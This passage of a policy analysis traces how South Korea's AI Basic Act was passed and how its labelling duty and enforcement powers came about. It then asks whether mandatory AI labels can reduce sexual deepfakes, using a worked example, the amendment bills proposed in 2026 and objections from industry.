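The two parties' policy chiefs agreed on an AI law on 13 November. Eight days later the committee's bill subcommittee approved a single text, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. The full committee passed it unanimously on 26 November. Specific details were still undisclosed at that point, Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*. The law covers the companies that develop models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, although the same article reported that it would probably leave those models out.

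The bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before the final vote. It approved the text on 17 December, as Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. Two weeks earlier, President Yoon had briefly imposed martial law, and members had new worries about AI. The Democrat Kim Yong-min asked whether the exemption for national defence might allow the use of AI to track lawmakers, as had happened during what Kim called the recent insurrection.

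Members also argued over the transparency article, which contains the labelling duty, but their dispute was about copyright. Jeong Hyang-mi, the Culture Ministry's copyright director, wanted the article to make companies disclose lists of the data they used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this unacceptable. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and complained that Jeong had ignored the proper hierarchy. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* records no argument about deepfakes at the session.

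On 26 December the Assembly passed the law with 260 votes out of 264. MSIT (2024) presented it as a framework for running AI policy, supporting the industry and building trust in the technology. Seth Hays, a policy consultant, told Andrews that the law dealt with immediate public concerns and gave labelling as an example. Andrews also noted that the law passed during the police crackdown on sexual deepfakes. The crackdown may well have made labels easier to defend. But according to Min, most of the debate on the second attempt at an AI law was about which government body would enforce it and how far regulation should go.

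### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 contains three duties, which Shin & Kim set out as follows:

- **Advance notice.** A company that uses high-impact or generative AI to provide a product or service must tell users beforehand that the product or service runs on AI. High-impact AI means systems in listed fields that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.
- **A label on generative output.** A company that provides generative AI, or a product or service based on it, must indicate that generative AI made the output.
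- **Clear disclosure of realistic fakes.** A company that uses AI to provide artificial sound, images or video that people would find hard to tell from reality must disclose that AI made them, in a way users can clearly recognise.

The paragraph on realistic fakes lets companies disclose the use of AI in artistic and creative works in a way that does not spoil their display or enjoyment. A film could, for instance, carry the notice in its credits instead of across the screen. Companies must still disclose the use of AI, so the allowance meets only part of the creators' objection. Asia Economy's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* shows that the basic duty still applied in July 2026, when Kim Woo-young tried to narrow it.

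Article 31 treats AI-made material as a transparency problem, as the bills had done before the crisis. It does not mention sex or consent. A company must label a realistic fake whether it shows an invented salesman in an advertisement or a real pupil's face on a naked body.

### The late addition of Article 40

The crisis had a more direct effect on enforcement. On the day of the subcommittee vote, MSIT added Article 40, which lets its officials investigate AI companies, enter their offices and examine their books and documents. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed in One Day*, the ministry told lawmakers it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, and they accepted it without much discussion.

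Without Article 40, the labelling duties would have had no sanction behind them. A company that fails to give users advance notice can be fined directly, but if it fails to label AI output or a realistic fake, MSIT must first investigate under Article 40 and order it to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine the company, up to ₩30 million, only if it disobeys that order, as Shin & Kim explain.

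This was a considerable change from the earlier bills. The civic groups' opinion found no penalties in the 11 bills for companies that broke their duties over high-risk AI, and the few penalties it did find had nothing to do with labels. The groups also complained that MSIT kept saying penalties would need social consensus. Three weeks later, the ministry itself brought in the investigation power. The groups' pressure for stronger enforcement may have contributed, but the reason MSIT gave was deepfakes. (For now the power is largely dormant. MSIT has suspended both investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year, according to 문 (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*.)

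Deepfake crimes only partly justified the broad power in Article 40. It lets officials check whether the company behind an image generator labels its output, but the police are still responsible for catching people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The article also covers safety duties for very large AI systems and for high-impact AI, which have little to do with faked images.

An aide to a committee member told Asia Economy anonymously that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants", and that this contradicted the law's purpose of promoting industry. "Whenever it wants" was an exaggeration, because MSIT must first find or suspect a violation, or receive a report or complaint. Still, the threshold is low, since a single complaint is enough to let officials into a company's offices.

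Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected on procedural grounds when the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee. The merged text contained an investigation power that was not in the original bills, and Park told the committee this was "not a desirable legislative direction", Asia Economy reported. The committee approved the bill the same day.

### Haste and the missing bans

Park's objection was part of a wider complaint about speed. The subcommittee met for five hours on 21 November and also approved bills on digital inclusion and mobile phone subsidies. Some people on the committee had not expected the AI bill to go through immediately. According to Asia Economy, lawmakers had discussed it only once before, on 3 September, a count that evidently leaves out the public hearing.

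Broadcasting politics had again taken up the committee's time. The committee had held a confirmation hearing from 18 to 20 November for Park Jang-beom, the nominee to head KBS, and staff in some members' offices then prepared overnight for the AI vote. Another aide told the newspaper that disputes over broadcasting pushed policy work aside.

The charge of haste is hard to dispute for Article 40, which lawmakers saw and approved on the same day. It is weaker for the labelling duty, because members had been proposing versions of the duty since 2023 and the main objections were already familiar.

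In a statement on 22 November, PSPD criticised the Assembly for failing to penalise "prohibited AI", meaning technologies that harm human dignity, peace or safety. It also doubted that "one or two non-transparent reviews" had allowed enough discussion. Asia Economy attributed the omission to industry's fear of excessive regulation. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles (2025) includes none on prohibited uses.

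Of the 11 bills that the civic groups compared, only Kwon Chil-seung's would have banned any AI. The groups welcomed that but wanted the law itself to name the banned uses, which Kwon's bill left to a presidential decree. Their examples, taken mostly from abroad, were social scoring, databases of faces collected from the internet, live biometric identification and predictive policing. They did not mention programs that turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Kwon's bill might have let the government add such programs to the banned list by decree, but the AI Basic Act gave it no comparable power.

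## Does the labelling duty reach sexual deepfakes?

The AI Basic Act does not ban any image tools, so it requires programs that turn photographs into sexual images to do little more than disclose that they use AI. Supporters hope these labels will help people and platforms spot abuse. Critics respond that the duty applies to companies, not to the individuals who make and share sexual deepfakes, and that those individuals can choose tools whose makers ignore Korean law.

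### Who must label, and how

The Act and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the Act's details, took effect on 22 January 2026. MSIT issued guidelines on how to comply and released a revised version on 27 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*.

The duty applies to companies that offer AI products or services to end users. In a newsletter for content companies, Shin & Kim give the examples of OpenAI and Naver, which develop their own models, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models. People and companies that only use these services do not have to label what they make. A YouTuber can post unlabelled videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and a film studio can use AI effects without labelling them. The Act also applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the Korean market or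 users in Korea.

Article 23 of the decree lets a company label most AI output with either a mark that people can perceive, such as a logo on the picture, or one that only software can read, such as a digital watermark or an entry in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture). A company that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. A notice on the screen is enough while the output stays inside an app, but the file itself must carry the label once a user can download or share it.

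The guidelines are stricter about realistic fakes, which they call deepfakes whether or not they are sexual. A machine-readable mark is not enough for these, and a video must show its label throughout unless it is an artistic or creative work. The decree itself is looser, allowing a notice that users can readily perceive "visually, audibly, or via software", in Shin & Kim's words, so a company might argue that a hidden mark is enough.

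Companies that defy an order to fix a missing label can be fined up to ₩30 million, but not before late January 2027. MSIT's grace period lasts at least a year from the day the Act took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*

### A worked example

Suppose a 16-year-old student makes a realistic sexual image of a classmate in one of the three ways below and posts it in a chat room.

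| Step | Who must label | Who must remove | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it with a Korean image service | The service | Nobody yet | The student, for making it |
| Makes it with a freely downloaded model | In practice, nobody | Nobody yet | The student, for making it |
| Makes it with a foreign Telegram bot | On paper, the bot's operator | Nobody yet | The student, and probably the operator |
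| Posts it in a chat room | Nobody | The platform, once it knows | The student, for distributing it; members who save or watch it; the platform, if it defies an order |

If the Korean service produces the image, it must put a visible mark on the file before the student downloads it. This meets its labelling duty, whatever the image shows. The student has already committed a crime, whether or not the image is labelled, but has no duty to label it and can crop the mark out. Shin & Kim note that there is currently no legal basis for penalising anyone except an AI business operator for removing a mark.

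A downloaded model runs on the student's own computer. Its developer might count as an AI business operator if it offers the model to people in Korea, but it neither sees nor delivers the image. The developer could build a watermark into the software, though someone with their own copy can usually switch it off.

The labelling duty applies more clearly to the bot. An AI business operator can be an individual, and the guidelines cover overseas providers, so an anonymous person who runs a bot for Korean users breaks the law with every unlabelled image. To enforce the duty, MSIT would first have to find that person. The Act requires foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative only if they have annual global revenue of ₩1 trillion, Korean AI revenue of ₩10 billion or a million daily users in Korea, according to 문. The Telegram channel that was turning photographs into sexual images in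 2024 had about 133,400 subscribers, far below the user threshold.

When the student posts the image, the labelling duty no longer applies, because the student is a user and the platform only carries the file. The platform has the same duty to remove the image whether or not it is labelled.

In practice, MSIT can therefore enforce the duty only against the Korean service and other companies it can identify. Some of the rooms that set off the crisis relied on bots. The practical value of labels depends largely on how many offenders use mainstream services instead, which is unclear.

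### What a label would do for the victim

In November 2026, a video spread on social media showing the chairmen of Samsung and SK, two of Korea's largest business groups, dancing side by side to a girl group's song. The faces had been added with AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄* (2026). A label can prevent most of the harm such a video could do, because the main risk is that someone believes it is real.

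The classmate's situation is different, because the student and the friends who asked to see the image already know that it is fake. A visible label would help her mainly if the image later reached a relative, teacher or employer who might take it for a real photograph, and only if nobody had cropped the label out.

Supporters' better answer is that software can use a label even when viewers ignore it. MSIT calls watermarks on AI content "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in its *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요* (2026) that watermarks, digital fingerprints and secure metadata help show who made a picture and whether AI altered it.

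A mark that names the service could help the police trace the student, because they could ask the service which account had requested the image. But the labelling duty only requires disclosing that AI made the output. Tracing would depend on services recording more than that and keeping those records.

Automatic filtering is the most promising use of AI marks. A platform could check each upload for a mark and run a second program to detect nudity. A file that triggered both checks would probably be a synthetic sexual image, and the platform could hold it back before anyone saw it. This could catch new images as well as copies of reported ones, and the victim would not have to find or report them. The filter could not tell whether the person shown was real or had agreed, so a platform would have to block all such images or have staff review them. Filtering private chats would also raise the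 objection to scanning that Open Net Korea made to detection duties.

The guidelines do little to make such filtering possible. For realistic fakes, they require a visible label, which the student can crop out, but the machine-readable mark that a filter needs is optional. The filter would also miss the output of a bot that adds no mark.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

Lawyers have also criticised the lack of any duty on platforms. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology, media and telecoms group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out that no clear rule makes social networks or streaming services keep a label in place. These platforms can therefore decide whether to keep a label that another company had to add. Park wanted a separate law for platforms rather than an amendment to the AI Basic Act, according to 홍 (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*.

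Assembly members had already proposed several changes. The committee is responsible for both Acts concerned, so all five bills below fall within its jurisdiction.

| Bill | Act | Main change to labels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sang-hwi (People Power Party), 12 February | AI Basic Act | Bans damaging, forging or altering a label, with a fine of up to ₩30 million | Introduced; later progress unclear |
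| Park Sung-hoon (People Power Party), 10 March | Network Act | Requires labels on AI-made sound, images and video, with a fine of up to ₩10 million | Introduced; later progress unclear |
| Label preservation bill, 18 June | Network Act | Sets rules for preserving AI labels | Under deliberation |
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party), 8 July | AI Basic Act | Exempts routine editing and changes that leave the meaning intact | Pending in August |
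| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party), 26 July | AI Basic Act | Makes developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add visible ones | Pending in August |

The last two were among nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act that members filed between 22 June and 3 August. 안 reported that by 7 August seven of the nine had gone to the committee and two were still open for public comment, but did not say which bills were in which group.

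Lee's bill comes closest to covering the student who crops out a logo, and it would be the first labelling rule to bind ordinary users. Lee's stated aim was to stop AI output from passing as human work or real events, according to Break News' *국민의힘 이상휘 의원, AI 생성물 표시 훼손·위변조 금지법 발의* (2026). The bill would do little more to deter sexual deepfakes, since the student already risks up to seven years in prison for the image itself.

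Park Sung-hoon, who sits on the finance committee, was mainly concerned with false answers from chatbots. According to Break News' *박성훈 의원, '엉터리 AI' 제동* (2026), Park's bill would require warnings on AI answers about medicine, law and finance, and would make the Korean agents of foreign companies accept complaints. A deepfake victim might use this process to complain about a large foreign service, but it wouldn't help against a bot with no Korean agent.

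The June bill matters more for filtering, because a platform's software can find a mark only if nobody has removed it before the content arrives. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* lists messaging services, which could include Telegram, among the businesses the bill covers. Ahn's bill would complement it by requiring developers to add the hidden mark, which is currently optional. Together, the bills would give filters many more marks to detect, but none in content from tools that never add them.

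Kim's bill would loosen the labelling duty but would not obviously exempt sexual deepfakes. It would exempt simple editing and AI that does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning, according to 박 (2026), in *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의*. Turning a school photograph into a nude plainly changes its meaning. The bill would also replace the allowance for artistic and creative works with one for "cultural products", a category from existing law on the cultural industries. These products would need only the least intrusive label.

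The government is working on its own changes to the Act. A study group that MSIT set up in March met 49 times, and the ministry planned a public hearing in December on its proposals. 홍 reported that these centre on whom the law binds. *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"* (김, 2026) also criticised the Act on this point, and called for Korea to spell out responsibilities at the development, operation and distribution stages as the EU made its own transparency rules more specific.

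The KCC's successor is preparing a separate law to protect users of AI services. *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026), in the Electronic Times, reports that the plans include rights to refuse AI and to ask for an explanation. A student whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has usually not used the service, so rights for users would not obviously help her.

### Objections from industry and a think tank

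The objections most relevant to deepfakes come from *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. ITIF argues that people who mean harm can easily strip watermarks, and that Korean users will still see unlabelled material on foreign platforms. As a result, it says, users may wrongly rely on labels to decide what to trust. More broadly, it objects that labelling does not address the underlying harm, whether disinformation, intellectual property theft or a harmful deepfake. ITIF would replace mandatory labels with specific laws, such as those against harassment, along with digital literacy and voluntary standards for attaching a secure record of a file's history.

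The cases of the student and the bot support the first two points. Labelling can also hurt victims, because once people expect AI pictures to carry a mark, an unmarked sexual deepfake looks more like a real photograph. But ITIF's alternative has much the same weakness. A secure record may be hard to forge, but someone can still remove it, and the operator of a sexual deepfake bot has even less reason to join a voluntary scheme than to obey a law. As for specific laws, Korea had widened its criminal ban on sexual deepfakes a year before ITIF wrote, so the Assembly did not have to choose between punishment and labels.

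The trade groups were more concerned with which company should carry the duty. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA (2025) asked for it to fall only on deployers, the companies that build a model into a service for the public. Developers, especially foreign ones, often cannot see how a customer has adapted a model or presents its output. CCIA also asked Korea to accept one clear notice for several duties, recognise equivalent foreign rules, and delay enforcement by at least six months and preferably a year. MSIT's grace period met the last request. The comments do not discuss sexual deepfakes. Under the proposal, though, nobody would have to label one that the student makes at home with a downloadable model, because the model's developer would be excused and the student is not a deployer.

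BSA's opinion on the draft decree (2025) proposed moving the duty further from AI companies by placing it on whoever posts or distributes a realistic fake, and requiring disclosure only when someone makes the fake public. BSA argued that the person who posts a picture knows its context, whereas an AI company would have to guess and would end up labelling too much. That is reasonable for an advertiser or a broadcaster, but with a sexual deepfake the duty would fall on the person least likely to obey it, and an image kept on a phone would need no label.

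BSA's other requests had little to do with sexual deepfakes. It asked for an exemption for minor edits such as adjusting brightness, as in the EU, and Kim Woo-young's bill would now create a similar exemption. It also opposed the one-time notice that must accompany a machine-readable mark, but MSIT kept the notice requirement. Finally, it wanted officials to get court approval before inspecting a company's offices.

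Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law* reported that Korean start-ups complained the law's wording was too vague. Queries to MSIT's help desk suggest that they were right, and that companies were still unsure what to label eight months after the law took effect. By late September 2026, the desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, 212 of them about the transparency duty, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

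### Evidence on whether labels reduce abuse

MSIT, the law firms and the industry groups have argued over the duty, but none has reported a measured effect on sexual deepfakes in Korea. An early effect would be surprising, since a company that ignores the duty risks no fine before 2027. The police figures for 2025 predate the duty, so they are at most a rough baseline.

Crackdowns affect the count so much that even a sharp change in later figures would be hard to attribute to labels. The regulator could get better evidence by recording whether each sexual deepfake it reviews carries a visible or hidden mark and, where known, which tool made it. If many carried marks, filtering could catch a good share of them. If almost none did, investigators would still need to find out whether offenders were stripping the marks or using tools that never added them, because a ban on tampering would address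 only the stripping.
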